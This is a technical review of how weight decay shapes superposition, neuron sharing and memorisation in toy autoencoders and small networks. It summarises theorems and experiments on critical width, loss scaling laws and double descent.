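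For inputs with several dimensions, the result is approximate and requires many tasks. Suppose a neuron's weights for all the other tasks have a combined norm of 10. A weight of 1 for one more task then raises the penalty by √101 − 10, or about 0.05. For a small weight u, the increase is close to u²/20. Each task therefore has a nearly quadratic penalty on its weights, which favours small contributions from many of the shared neurons. By contrast, a task trained alone has an absolute-value penalty, which favours a few neurons with larger weights. The multi-task problem thus resembles a kernel method, namely regression on a fixed set of functions with a squared penalty. The theorem assumes that tasks are assigned to outputs at random, and its approximation improves as the number of tasks grows.

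One example of this uses eight points at the corners of two squares, one inside the other. Training on this task alone could produce several quite different surfaces. Training on it together with 100 randomly labeled tasks produced nearly identical surfaces, which were often much smoother.

### Where the theorems stop

The sharing argument depends on the activation function. *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) examines threshold neurons, which switch on at full strength once their input is high enough. Shrinking such a neuron's input weights doesn't change its output, so weight decay can bring them arbitrarily close to zero. Three sets of input weights then add no more to the weight penalty than one, which removes the main advantage of sharing neurons.

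Two other papers extend the theory for ReLU networks. *A Spectral Framework for Closed-Form Relative Density Estimation* (2026) applies weight decay to neurons shared by a continuous range of output functions, so an integral replaces the sum over tasks. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) places the single-output theory in a general framework and notes that analogous results hold for several outputs.

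Attention layers let a Transformer combine information from different positions in a text. They need a different argument because they multiply pairs of weight matrices without a ReLU between them. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) showed that wherever the gradient of the penalised loss is zero, the squared penalty on two such matrices equals λ times the nuclear norm of their product. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along different perpendicular directions. A matrix with three identical rows of length 1 has a nuclear norm of 1.73, and one with three perpendicular rows of length 1 has a nuclear norm of 3. These values match those for shared and separate neurons, but here weight decay favours few directions rather than few neurons.

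AdamW complicates both results. Xie and Li derived a constraint for it that limits only the largest weight, so three copies of a neuron with weights of 1 can satisfy it as easily as one shared neuron. But Kobayashi and colleagues found that AdamW behaved much like the squared penalty in attention layers. In a small Transformer trained to recall paired symbols, the two matrices approached the predicted balance, and they did so faster under stronger decay. In a language model with 125 million parameters, the matrix products also used fewer directions under stronger decay. These experiments didn't measure whether separate tasks shared neurons.

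Nakhleh and colleagues leave open whether training finds the best solutions that the theorems describe, although their small networks appeared to find them. Merging two neurons lowers the penalised loss when their directions are close enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will bring them that close.

Finally, the theorems are about the number of neurons rather than features, and the results on the best possible solutions assume a network with enough neurons. The theorems therefore don't cover networks that store features in superposition. When weight decay removes neurons, it can leave fewer dimensions for the remaining features. Their overlap could then rise or fall, depending on how many features the network also drops.

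## Toy networks without a weight penalty

With weight decay, a network drops a feature when storing it reduces the error by less than its vector adds to the penalty. A network can also drop features without this penalty, because every extra vector interferes with the others. To isolate the effect of weight decay, researchers need to know which features a toy network stores without it.

### Which features share a dimension

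In a larger version of the five-feature experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained toy autoencoders with 20 features and five dimensions. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was active in every input, the network represented the five most important features in one dimension each and left out the other 15. A network without the ReLU does this at any level of sparsity.

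As the features became sparser, the ReLU network stored more of them. It began by placing less important features in opposite pairs, while the most important ones kept their own dimensions. At high sparsity, all the features it stored were in superposition, and many biases were negative. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

To isolate the effect of importance, Elhage and colleagues gave a network two features and one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, and varied the second's from 0.1 to 10 and how often the features were active from 100% to 1% of inputs. At each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting map, which they call a phase diagram, has three regions, in which the network stores only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions. It stores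 only the more important feature when features are frequent and both when they are rare.

The comparison of losses from the calculation of opposite pairs gives the boundary between these regions. If the less important feature has I times the importance of the other, and strengths lie between 0 and 1, the pair has the lower loss when

p < 4I / (2 + 5I).

For two equally important features, this is the earlier limit of 4/7, or 57%. If one is ten times as important as the other, the limit falls to 16%, because interference causes errors in the more important feature, and those errors count for much more.

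This also explains why the least important stored features are the first to share. At frequencies below 51%, the sixth feature in the 20-feature network could share a dimension with the fifth, which is only slightly more important. Sharing with the first feature would be worthwhile only below 24%.

With three features in two dimensions, the network can either pair the third feature with one of the others, or pair the first two and give the third its own dimension. Elhage and colleagues again found sharp boundaries between these arrangements as they varied importance and sparsity.

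### Fractions of a dimension

If all features are equally important and equally frequent, the vectors often form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues studied these shapes in networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions. They divided the number of dimensions by ‖W‖², their rough count of stored features, to get the average number of dimensions per feature. As sparsity rose, this average fell unevenly, staying near 1/2 over a wide range in which the networks stored most features in pairs with opposite vectors.

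They also defined a dimensionality for each individual feature:

D_i = ‖w_i‖² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)²

Here ŵ_i is w_i rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature that is perpendicular to all others has D_i = 1. In an opposite pair of unit vectors, the sum is 1 + 1, so each feature has half a dimension. In a pentagon of unit vectors, the feature itself contributes 1, its two neighbours contribute 0.095 each, and the two far vectors contribute 0.65 each. The sum is 2.5, so each feature has 2/5 of a dimension.

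In the trained networks, the values of D_i clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a shape.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

These shapes, called polytopes, resemble solutions to the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel each other spread out on a sphere. A network with many dimensions can combine several small shapes by placing them at right angles. For example, a triangle and an opposite pair together fit five features into three dimensions. The triangle's features interfere with each other but not with the pair, which limits how many features can disturb the reading of any one. Elhage and colleagues warn that this geometry may be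 partly a peculiarity of their toy model.

Changing the frequency of a single feature can change how all the feature vectors are arranged. In a network with five equally important features in two dimensions, each active in 5% of inputs, the vectors form a regular pentagon. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature rarer, the other four vectors moved closer to its vector. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement switched to two opposite pairs, and the rare feature's vector had length zero. This happened without a weight penalty, since the loss contained only the weighted squared error.

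### Weight decay in the original code

The training code may still have applied some weight decay. *Demonstrating Superposition*, a blog post that rebuilds the toy model in C, reports that the original paper's example code uses an optimiser with weight decay. *Toy Model of Superposition*, a browser version based on that code, uses the AdamW optimiser with λ = 0.0001, but the original code may have used a different value. PyTorch's AdamW defaults to λ = 0.01. If the original code used this default with a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay shrank each weight by one part in 100,000 per step.

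Weight decay of this size probably does not explain the shapes, since the C version in *Demonstrating Superposition* produced the pentagon with plain gradient descent and no regularisation. But even weak decay could shift the frequency at which a feature disappears, so the boundaries in the original diagrams are an imperfect baseline.

### Ten thousand identical features

Guo and colleagues provide a cleaner baseline because they trained their networks using Adam with no weight decay. Their main experiments used 10,000 equally important features, with strengths between 0 and 2. In the first set of experiments, each feature appeared independently in 0.5% of inputs, so 50 were active at a time on average. They varied the width m and trained each network for 30,000 steps, with a new batch of 10,000 random inputs at each step.

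In narrow networks, the features separated into two groups, one with vectors of roughly length 1 and the other with vectors of almost zero length. As the width increased, more features joined the first group, until the second disappeared and all 10,000 features had vectors of similar length. Guo and colleagues call the two states partial and full representation.

Every feature's vector had length 1 at the start of training. Since there was no weight decay, only the gradient of the error could have shrunk the missing features' vectors to zero. All features had the same frequency and importance, so which ones disappeared must have depended on the random starting directions and training batches.

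To count the stored features, Guo and colleagues used a quantity called the participation ratio:

r = (Σ s_i²)² / Σ s_i⁴, where s_i = ‖w_i‖.

If k vectors have the same length and the rest have length zero, r equals k. Vectors with lengths close to zero add little to r. For example, r is 3.04 for three vectors of length 1 and two of length 0.1.

Weight decay can both shorten feature vectors and remove them. ‖W‖² combines these two effects, but the participation ratio r separates them. If every vector shrinks to half its length, r stays the same, while ‖W‖² falls to a quarter of its value, as it could if the network had dropped most of its features.

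In Guo and colleagues' experiments, r was greater than m at every width, so even the networks that represented only some of the features stored those features in superposition. The number of stored features per dimension was highest near the change from partial to full representation.

### The critical width

Guo and colleagues define the critical width, m*, as the width of the narrowest network that stores every feature. They estimated it by comparing the error from leaving a feature out with the error from storing it.

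If the network leaves a feature out, the error on that feature equals the feature's variance, which is about (4/3)p for a rare feature. With p = 0.005, this is about 0.0067 at any network width.

If the network stores the feature, the error comes from interference. At any moment, 99.5% of the stored features are inactive, and the network should return zero for each of them. Their biases must therefore be negative enough to remove nearly all the interference. With 50 active features out of 10,000, the best bias is about 3.3 standard deviations of the interference below zero. As in the pentagon, this bias also lowers the readings of active features, and longer vectors can't correct that for every strength at once. Guo and colleagues calculate that the remaining error per feature, when the network stores all of them, is approximately

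2σ² × p × (Ē/m) × log(n/Ē).

Here Ē is the mean number of active features, σ² is the variance of their strengths (1/3 for strengths between 0 and 2), and log is the natural logarithm. For the main experiment, this comes to 0.88/m.

The error from storing a feature equals the error from leaving it out at a width of about 132. But the critical width is twice as large, because storing one more feature also increases the interference on every feature already stored. For strengths between 0 and 2, the estimate is

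m* ≈ Ē log(n/Ē),

or about 265 in the main experiment. The table gives this estimate for several values of Ē, with 10,000 features.

| Mean number of active features | Estimated critical width | Features per dimension at that width |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69 | 145 |
| 50 | 265 | 38 |
| 100 | 461 | 22 |
| 200 | 782 | 13 |

A network can therefore store every feature in far fewer dimensions than there are features, if few features are active at once. Below the critical width, storing more features in superposition still reduces the loss, but only up to a certain number. For a width of 100 and an average of 50 active features, the formula gives an optimum of about 3,800 stored features out of 10,000.

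The formula is only a rough guide to trained networks. Guo and colleagues judge that networks with 50 active features represent them fully at widths of 350 and above, so the formula's estimate of 265 appears somewhat low. The formula also predicts that the critical width rises when strengths vary more, but in the experiments it fell. The formula assumes that many features are active but that they are a tiny fraction of the total. When the researchers calculated the loss numerically without this assumption, the results matched the trained networks much more closely, and the critical width fell when strengths varied more.

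It seems unlikely that thousands of features disappeared because training got stuck rather than because dropping them lowered the loss. Training can get stuck when a feature has a negative bias and a very short vector, because its output stays at zero and the ReLU passes back no gradient that could restore it. Guo and colleagues noticed a small effect of this kind. The best bias for a missing feature is slightly positive, but the trained biases usually remained negative. This added an error of only 0.000025 per feature, compared with 0.0067 from leaving the feature out. The number of stored features was also close to the calculated optimum and barely changed across ten random starts, and training for up to 50,000 steps didn't alter the results.

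The same comparison gives a rough prediction for weight decay. If a penalty adds λ for each stored feature of length 1, and the errors are summed over features, then storing a feature reduces the loss by 0.0067 − λ before interference, instead of 0.0067. In the main experiment, the estimated critical width rises from 265 to about 310 at λ = 0.001 and about 480 at λ = 0.003. When λ is above 0.0067, no width is large enough. This estimate ignores that vectors can also shrink, but it suggests that weight decay and a shortage of dimensions can both keep a network from storing the same features. Missing features alone therefore don't show which of the two was responsible.

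### How the loss changes

Well below the critical width, most of the loss comes from missing features. In the main experiment, the loss in this range is close to 0.0067 per feature and falls only slowly as the network gets wider. Well above the critical width, all of the loss comes from interference. It is about 0.0009 at a width of 1,000, and doubling the width roughly halves it.

Sparsity also affects each side differently. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the loss in very narrow networks, because each missing feature causes errors twice as often. At a width of 1,000, going from 50 to 100 active features multiplies the predicted loss by about 3.5, because each stored feature is active twice as often and receives about twice as much squared interference when active. Together these would multiply the loss by about four, but the logarithm lowers the factor.

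In fully representing networks, the trained loss was slightly lower than predicted. Guo and colleagues traced this to their assumption that interference follows a bell curve. To study the overlaps in isolation, they trained a variant that forced all vectors to have the same length. Its average squared overlap reached the minimum set by the Welch bound. In wider networks, however, the vectors were arranged so that large positive interference, which gets past the ReLU, was rarer than under a bell curve.

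### In what sense this is a phase transition

The toy model has both abrupt phase transitions, like ice melting, and continuous ones, like a magnet gradually losing its magnetisation as it heats up.

The best arrangement switches abruptly from a pentagon to two opposite pairs where their loss curves cross. The lowest achievable loss is continuous at the crossing, but its slope jumps. Training does not always find the better arrangement, so Elhage and colleagues trained each small network several times and kept the version with the lowest loss.

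The change that Guo and colleagues found is continuous. The fraction of stored features, r/n, rises steadily with width until it reaches 1, and stays there. This fraction plays the same role as magnetisation in a magnet. The loss also changes smoothly on each side of the critical width, but it depends on width differently on the two sides. The transition is sharp only in the limit of very large networks, where many features are active but make up a tiny fraction of the total. In a finite network, the bend is slightly rounded. This may be why Guo and colleagues saw no peak in the random variation of the loss near the transition, although one would be expected from physics.

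### The link to compressed sensing

The formula for the critical width has the same form as a classical result in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. On the order of k log(n/k) random measurements are enough to recover a signal of n numbers if only k of those numbers are non-zero. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the signal's numbers, just as each of the m entries in the toy network's hidden state is a weighted sum of the feature values. The number of measurements therefore corresponds to the network's width m, and k corresponds to the number of active features.

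However, the two results concern different problems. Compressed sensing is about whether a decoder can recover the signal, and the decoder may use a long calculation. The toy network has only one step, in which it subtracts a threshold and applies the ReLU, and it can leave some features out. Guo and colleagues point out that the two limits are nevertheless the same up to a constant. According to the theory of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, as the width shrinks, a single thresholding step can no longer identify the active features at about the same point where a trained network stops storing every feature.

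### Features with unequal frequencies

Guo and colleagues also trained networks in which some features appeared more often than others. They made the frequency of feature i proportional to i^(−0.2), with an average of 10 features active at a time. The most frequent feature appeared in about 0.5% of inputs and the rarest in about 0.08%.

Narrow networks tended to store the more frequent features, and wider ones added the rarer features last. Leaving out a very rare feature causes little error, so the network stores it only when interference is low. The critical width was therefore higher than with equal frequencies, but the loss was lower. The network gave more frequent features a larger share of the hidden space, and they received less interference.

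Weight decay also removes rare features first, so the lengths of the remaining vectors may be more informative than the order of removal. In networks without weight decay, Guo and colleagues found that more frequent stored features had slightly shorter vectors. These features receive less interference, so their biases can be less negative and their vectors need less extra length to compensate. The one-feature calculation with a penalty instead gives longer vectors for more frequent features.

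This comparison works only when stored and missing features form separate groups. Guo and colleagues found that the groups remained distinct when the exponent of i was no more negative than about −1. At −2, feature vectors varied continuously in length even in narrow networks without weight decay, with no clear boundary between stored and missing features.

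## Toy networks in which weight decay is varied

Without weight decay, the toy networks of Guo and colleagues stored more features than they had dimensions at every width. Liu and colleagues trained nearly the same autoencoder with different strengths of weight decay. They used 1,000 features and trained a network for every combination of six widths from 10 to 100, ten strengths of weight decay from −1 to 1, and 17 distributions of feature frequencies, or 1,020 networks in total.

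The frequency of feature i was proportional to 1/i^α, with α at most 2. At α = 0 all features are equally frequent, and at α = 1 the tenth is a tenth as frequent as the first. On average one feature was active per input, with a strength between 0 and 2. Each network trained for 20,000 steps, with a new batch of 2,048 random inputs at every step.

### Positive and negative weight decay

Liu and colleagues used a modified AdamW. Besides the update from the loss, each step changed every feature vector in one of two ways, depending on the sign of λ:

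λ ≥ 0: new w_i = w_i − ηλ w_i

λ < 0: new w_i = w_i + η|λ| (1 − ‖w_i‖) ŵ_i

Here ŵ_i is w_i rescaled to length 1. The update is ordinary weight decay when λ is positive, and it moves the vector's length towards 1 when λ is negative. With a learning rate of 0.01 and λ = −1, a vector of length 0.2 grows to 0.208 in one step, and one of length 1.5 shrinks to 1.495.

This is a separate regulariser, equivalent to gradient descent on the squared difference between a vector's length and 1. Reversing the sign of weight decay would instead lengthen every vector without limit. The regulariser pushes hardest on the shortest vectors, which makes it hard for a feature to disappear. Ordinary decay, by contrast, removes less from a vector as it gets shorter.

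The scale from −1 to 1 therefore uses different rules on either side of zero and does not include zero itself. The ten settings are evenly spaced, so the two nearest to zero are about −0.11 and 0.11. Even 0.11 is strong in these runs, because the learning rates of all 20,000 steps add up to about 100. At that setting, a weight that no longer received any gradient from the loss would shrink to less than 0.00002 of its size over that many steps.

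### Which features keep their vectors

Liu and colleagues measured superposition by φ½, their name for the fraction of features whose vectors were longer than ½. The cutoff mattered little when weight decay was positive, because most vectors then had lengths close to 0 or 1.

When weight decay was negative, φ½ was close to 1, so nearly all 1,000 features had long vectors even in 10 dimensions. Liu and colleagues call this strong superposition. When weight decay was positive, φ½ fell towards m/n, so the network stored roughly as many features as it had dimensions, mostly the frequent ones. They call this weak superposition. The pattern was similar at all six widths and across the range of α.

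Liu and colleagues could vary the amount of superposition by changing only the weight decay, with the data held fixed. In earlier experiments, Elhage and colleagues had varied it by changing how sparse the features were, which also changes how hard the task is.

Networks came closest to storing exactly the m most frequent features in perpendicular directions when weight decay was about 0.5. Weaker decay could leave some superposition. Stronger decay also removed features that could have had their own dimension, as expected from the threshold calculation for a single feature. Near λ = 1, and with α above 1, networks could store fewer than m features, and the number stored sometimes did not grow as the network got wider.

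The conditions here make AdamW more likely to drop rare features, though it does not necessarily do so. At α = 1, the rarest feature is active in about one input in 7,500, so it is missing from roughly three batches out of four. In those batches, weight decay keeps shrinking the feature's vector and the loss does nothing to maintain it.

Liu and colleagues did not test λ = 0, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from ordinary decay and how much from the pull towards length 1. Guo and colleagues' results help because they used neither. For 1,000 equally frequent features with one active at a time, their estimate of the critical width is about 7, which is below the width of Liu and colleagues' narrowest network. The estimate is rough here because it assumes that many features are active. It still suggests that a network with even frequencies would have stored every feature at λ =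 0, and that the negative settings mostly preserved what the loss already favoured.

Weak superposition is the state that needs explaining, because Guo and colleagues showed that when features are rare and independent, a network can always lower its error by adding a feature beyond the first m. A network that stores only m features under positive weight decay therefore trades some accuracy for smaller weights.

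A long vector doesn't guarantee that the network can read the feature well. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines features as being in superposition when their directions overlap and a decoder of a stated type can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. φ½ doesn't directly test either condition. In 10 dimensions, 1,000 well-spread vectors of length 1 have a typical overlap of about 0.32, so each active feature adds a sizeable error to the readings of many others. The loss measures how serious these errors are.

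### The loss when features are missing

Under weak superposition, nearly all the error comes from the features that the network has dropped. If it reproduces the stored features perfectly and returns zero for the others, the loss summed over features is

(4/3) × (the sum of p_i over the dropped features),

where 4/3 is the average squared strength of an active feature. Liu and colleagues put the measured φ½ into this formula, and the result closely matched the losses of the trained networks. The actual losses were slightly higher, because the stored features were not exactly the most frequent ones.

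Widening such a network helps more when the next features it would store are more frequent. Suppose α = 1 and the network stores exactly the m most frequent of the 1,000 features. The features beyond the tenth account for 61% of all activations, and those beyond the hundredth for 31%, so making the network ten times as wide, from m = 10 to m = 100, only roughly halves its loss.

If α is greater than 1 and there are many more features than dimensions, the summed frequency of the features beyond the m-th is proportional to 1/m^(α−1). The loss then follows a power law in the width, with exponent α − 1. For α = 1.5, doubling the width multiplies the loss by about 0.71. To test this, Liu and colleagues took the nine combinations of decay and α, out of 170, that came closest to storing exactly the first m features. The exponents in these cases were close to α − 1. Because the cases were selected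 this way, they confirm the formula for networks that store exactly the first m features, but they don't show that every positive decay produces such networks.

A larger experiment shows how much the results depend on feature frequencies. Liu and colleagues trained networks with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024 on three frequency distributions, using λ = 0.1 for weak superposition and λ = −1 for strong. The middle columns of the table, calculated from these distributions, give the share of activations that belongs to dropped features if a network stores only the m most frequent ones. The last column gives the exponent that Liu and colleagues measured under strong superposition. An exponent of 1 means that the loss is proportional to 1/m.

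| Frequency of feature i | Share dropped, m = 8 | m = 128 | m = 1,024 | Measured exponent, strong superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to e^(−i/400) | 98% | 73% | 8% | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
| Proportional to i^(−1.2) | 51% | 23% | 10% | 1.0 ± 0.1 |
| Proportional to n − i | 99.8% | 97.5% | 81% | 0.89 ± 0.05 |

When feature frequencies fall linearly, making a network without superposition 128 times as wide lowers its loss by only about a fifth. When they fall exponentially, such a network's loss falls slowly at first as width grows and then quickly, so it does not follow a power law. Under strong superposition, all three losses are close to power laws with similar exponents. Two of the three fits leave out the two narrowest networks, whose losses did not lie on the fitted line.

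### The loss when vectors overlap

When every feature has a long vector, the network represents all the features, so the loss comes from interference. The squared errors are proportional to the squared overlaps between vectors. By the argument behind the Welch bound, the average squared overlap is at least about 1/m when the features far outnumber the m dimensions. A network that spreads its vectors well should therefore have a loss proportional to 1/m, whatever the feature frequencies.

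Liu and colleagues measured exponents near 1 whenever the frequencies were not too uneven. They only sketched a derivation, for inputs with exactly one active feature, and could not solve for the best weights even in that case. Guo and colleagues later derived the 1/m law in more detail and confirmed it above the critical width in networks without any weight decay, so the law is not a by-product of pulling every vector towards length 1.

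The two groups disagree about how the loss depends on the number of active features. In Liu and colleagues' networks, which had between one and about seven and a half active features on average, the loss was roughly proportional to that number. Guo and colleagues found that it grew nearly quadratically above the critical width. Liu and colleagues' networks may have had too few active features for Guo and colleagues' theory, which applies when many are active. Liu and colleagues also used uneven feature frequencies (α = 1) in this test, which may explain the difference too.

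#### How the frequent features are arranged

Under strong superposition, the lengths of the vectors formed two groups, one slightly above 1 and the other slightly below. Frequent features were more likely to be in the group with longer vectors. In m dimensions, that group contained about m²/2 features, up to the limit of 1,000, so it contained about 310 in 25 dimensions.

This number is close to m(m + 1)/2, the largest number of vectors that can form an equiangular tight frame. The overlaps within the longer group also resembled those in such a frame. Their average square was near the Welch minimum, and when the features had similar frequencies, the squared overlaps varied much less than among random vectors. The network had nearly reached an arrangement in which every pair of frequent features interferes by the same small amount. In Liu and colleagues' simplified picture, the rarer features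 share the remaining space, where they may overlap heavily with one another.

The vector lengths conflict with Guo and colleagues' finding that more frequent features have slightly shorter vectors. Guo and colleagues used no weight decay and only mildly uneven frequencies, so either the pull towards length 1 or the steeper frequencies could explain the difference. In networks with negative weight decay, a vector's length is therefore poor evidence of how long it would have been under the loss alone.

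#### Very uneven frequencies

For large α, the loss under strong superposition fell faster than 1/m, and the exponent rose with α. To explain this, Liu and colleagues conjecture that the m²/2 most frequent features interfere so little that their errors are negligible, while the errors on the rest do not shrink as the network widens. The loss would then be proportional to the summed frequency of the features beyond the first m²/2, which falls as 1/m^(2(α−1)). The measured exponents were close to the predicted 2(α−1).

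The conjecture can hold only over a limited range of widths. If the frequent features contribute even a small error proportional to 1/m, then for α above 1.5 that error falls more slowly with width than the rest of the error and eventually exceeds it. A test by Liu and colleagues also counts against the conjecture. They trained networks with widths from 50 to 150, where m²/2 exceeds 1,000 and every feature could belong to the well-spread group. The conjecture then gives no reason for the exponent to depend on α, but for α above 1.5 the exponent still rose with α, though it stayed below 2(α − 1).

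They conclude that dividing the features into two groups is too simple. A feature's share of the space more likely grows continuously with its frequency. The average squared overlap over all vectors followed 1/m even for large α, so the faster fall in the loss probably comes from the frequent features, whose overlaps shrink faster than average and count for more in the loss.

*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) studies how the loss of a linear network falls during training, which Liu and colleagues did not examine, and describes a similar contrast. The exponent of the training curve depends on the statistics of the data when there is no superposition, but no longer does once the features are mixed together.

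At equal width, the networks with more superposition had lower loss. But every batch contained new data, so the networks could not overfit, and weight decay could not provide its usual benefit.

### Two features with a penalty in the loss

*Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* complements Liu and colleagues' work by testing two-feature networks with weight decay as a penalty in the loss, at strengths from λ = 0 to 0.1. Superposition becomes rarer as λ rises, which matches the direction of Liu and colleagues' results, although the test is informal and its results are noisy.

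By the post's formulas, storing two equally important features as an opposite pair is better than storing only one when λ is less than p(1 − p)/3, which is at most about 0.083. Superposition therefore disappears completely from the calculated diagram before λ reaches the top of its range.

The trained networks may also match the calculation only roughly because the two may use different losses. The loss written in the post averages the squared errors over the two features, but the code for the calculation sums them. If the networks were trained on the written loss, the penalty was twice as large relative to the error as in the calculation, and superposition should disappear at about 0.042.

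### Training on few examples

Weight decay is usually used to reduce overfitting, so it may affect superposition differently when data are scarce. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the toy autoencoder on fixed sets of examples, from a handful to many thousands. The inputs had 10,000 equally important features, each active in 0.1% of inputs, and were rescaled to length 1. Most of the autoencoders had two hidden dimensions.

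Each input has about ten active features, and two random inputs share an active feature only about 1% of the time, so most pairs of examples are perpendicular. For the network, a training example in a small set is much like a feature that is active exactly once.

With few training examples, the 10,000 feature vectors formed a disorderly scatter, but the hidden states of the examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network had stored the examples themselves in superposition. With many examples, five of the features formed a pentagon, and the network mostly did not store the other 9,995. The five are general features, meaning they also help with inputs outside the training set.

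Henighan and colleagues tracked the change by extending the dimensionality measure D_i from features to examples. In small datasets of T examples, each example had a dimensionality of 2/T, the value for a regular polygon in two dimensions. In large datasets, only the five features of the pentagon had a large dimensionality. At intermediate dataset sizes, both examples and features had low dimensionality, and the geometry followed no clear pattern.

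As the amount of training data grew, the test loss rose to a peak in this middle range and then fell, a pattern called double descent. This pattern often appears when the training labels contain errors, but here the targets were exact. Henighan and colleagues attribute the peak to the unavoidable error in representing 10,000 features with two numbers.

The differences in test loss were tiny. Because every input has length 1, a network that always returned zero would have a loss of 1. The test loss peaked at about 1.01, and storing five equally important features out of 10,000 can reduce the loss by only about 0.05%. These experiments show more about what the network stores than about how useful the stored features are.

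#### Why stored examples need large weights

Storing examples in a polygon requires long vectors, for the same reason that the pentagon of features does. If the examples have no active features in common, the network reproduces all of them exactly when the squared length of each hidden state is

1 / (1 − cos(360°/T)).

| Examples T | Length of each hidden state | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|
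| 5 | 1.20 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 2.29 | 52 |
| 30 | 6.8 | 1,370 |
| 100 | 22.5 | 50,700 |

The sum of squared weights needed to store examples grows roughly as the cube of the number of examples, whereas a pentagon of five general features needs a sum of only about 7. The trained networks also had their largest weights when they stored examples, and the weights fell sharply once the dataset was big enough for general features. Weight decay should therefore discourage memorising examples, which it could do either by making the network switch to general features sooner or by reducing the damage before it switches.

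### Does weight decay bring general features sooner?

Henighan and colleagues used AdamW with λ = 0.01 by default. They also varied λ in networks with four hidden dimensions, which train more reliably than those with two. Less weight decay and longer training each made the peak in test loss higher, while a decay of 1.0 removed the peak.

The default decay of 0.01 was very mild. The learning rates add up to about 25 over the 50,000 steps, so this decay would shrink a weight that no longer received any gradient from the loss by only 22%. Liu and colleagues' weakest positive setting gives about 40 times as much cumulative decay. At λ = 1.0 the cumulative decay is comparable to theirs, which makes the removal of the peak less surprising.

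Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, replicated the two-dimensional experiments in a comment that Henighan and colleagues published with their paper. He found the same progression from stored examples through a disorderly middle range to general features, but his numbers differed considerably from theirs.

| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn |
|---|---|---|
| Polygon of examples breaks down | about 700 examples | about 100 examples |
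| General features appear | 5,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
| Highest test loss | about 1.01 | up to 5,000 |

Neither side could find the cause, though Henighan and colleagues suspected that some training setting differed. In *More findings on memorization and double descent*, Marius Hobbhahn replicated part of the work with a tenth as many features, which he also made less sparse. He still found double descent, including when he used other loss functions and when he added an extra ReLU between the layers. The sequence thus seems to occur reliably, though not at consistent dataset sizes.

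Jermyn then tested what determines the dataset size at which general features appear. Henighan and colleagues had suggested two possibilities. The network might switch to general features when it can no longer store the examples, for instance because weight decay limits the size of its weights. In that case, stronger decay should make the switch happen at smaller dataset sizes. Alternatively, the network might switch when each feature has appeared often enough, in different combinations, for training to separate it from the others.

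The switch stayed at the same dataset size when Jermyn varied weight decay. It moved when he varied sparsity, happening once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the training set. This favors the explanation based on the data over the one based on decay. The match was less close in networks with more than two dimensions, and Jermyn thought something else might also be involved.

Together with the test-loss results, this suggests that weight decay limits the harm from memorised examples without reducing the amount of data needed to find general features. This conclusion is tentative because the two sets of results come from networks of different widths. It also contrasts with the grokking experiments of Power, Burda and colleagues, in which weight decay reduced the amount of data that networks needed.

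The choice of optimiser could explain why the switch did not move. Jermyn followed the original recipe, in which AdamW processes the whole training set at every step. Xie and Li's theorem applies under these conditions, and AdamW then limits the largest weight but sets no minimum frequency for what the network stores. If weight decay were instead a penalty in the loss, an example that occurs once among T would count as a feature of frequency 1/T. By the one-feature calculation, an example of length 1 would not be worth storing once T exceeded 2/λ, which is 200 examples at λ = 0.01. Increasing such a penalty might therefore make the network stop storing examples with a smaller training set, although it would still have to see the general features often enough to learn them.

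#### When examples and features compete

A network can also store examples and general features together. Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples, enough for it to learn five general features arranged in a pentagon, and included one example five times. The network stored this example alongside four general features, and the fifth disappeared. When he repeated more than five examples, the network stored five of them and none of the general features.

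He estimated how many repetitions this takes by comparing the benefit of storing a feature with that of memorising a repeated example. In a dataset of T examples, a feature with frequency p appears pT times, so storing it corrects about pT values. If there are n features, an example has about pn active ones, so memorising an example that appears R times corrects about R × pn values. The benefits are equal when R = T/n, regardless of sparsity. In his networks, the boundary was near 0.4 × T/n when the dataset was large relative to the number of features, and smaller datasets required more repetitions than the estimate.

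This calculation leaves out weight decay. A repeated example and a general feature each need a vector, so a penalty on squared weights would add a similar amount to the loss for either. Weight decay would therefore remove whichever reduces the error less for the same size of weights, whether that is the general feature or the repeated example.

### What toy autoencoders leave out

In every experiment in this section, the toy autoencoder's only task is to reproduce its input. It stores features but does not compute new ones from them, and it has no hidden neurons between writing the features and reading them back. These experiments therefore can't test the prediction that weight decay makes tasks share neurons, or show whether several learned algorithms come to occupy the same directions in the weights.

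Using a single matrix for writing and reading also lets a vector's length indicate whether its feature is stored. Henighan and colleagues note that separate matrices would probably resemble real networks more closely. But a feature could then have a short vector for writing and a long one for reading and still be recovered at full strength, so counting the vectors longer than ½ would no longer count the stored features.

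The researchers also knew every feature, because they had invented them. In a network trained on real data, only the training examples are known. Chris Olah, one of Henighan's co-authors, therefore computed a version of dimensionality for every training image in a preliminary study of a small classifier of handwritten digits with 512 hidden neurons. A few images had values almost 100 times as high as typical ones, and they tended to be strange-looking digits. He thought the network might have memorised them, but called the evidence far from conclusive. He did not vary weight decay, so the study doesn't show whether stronger decay would have removed these special cases.

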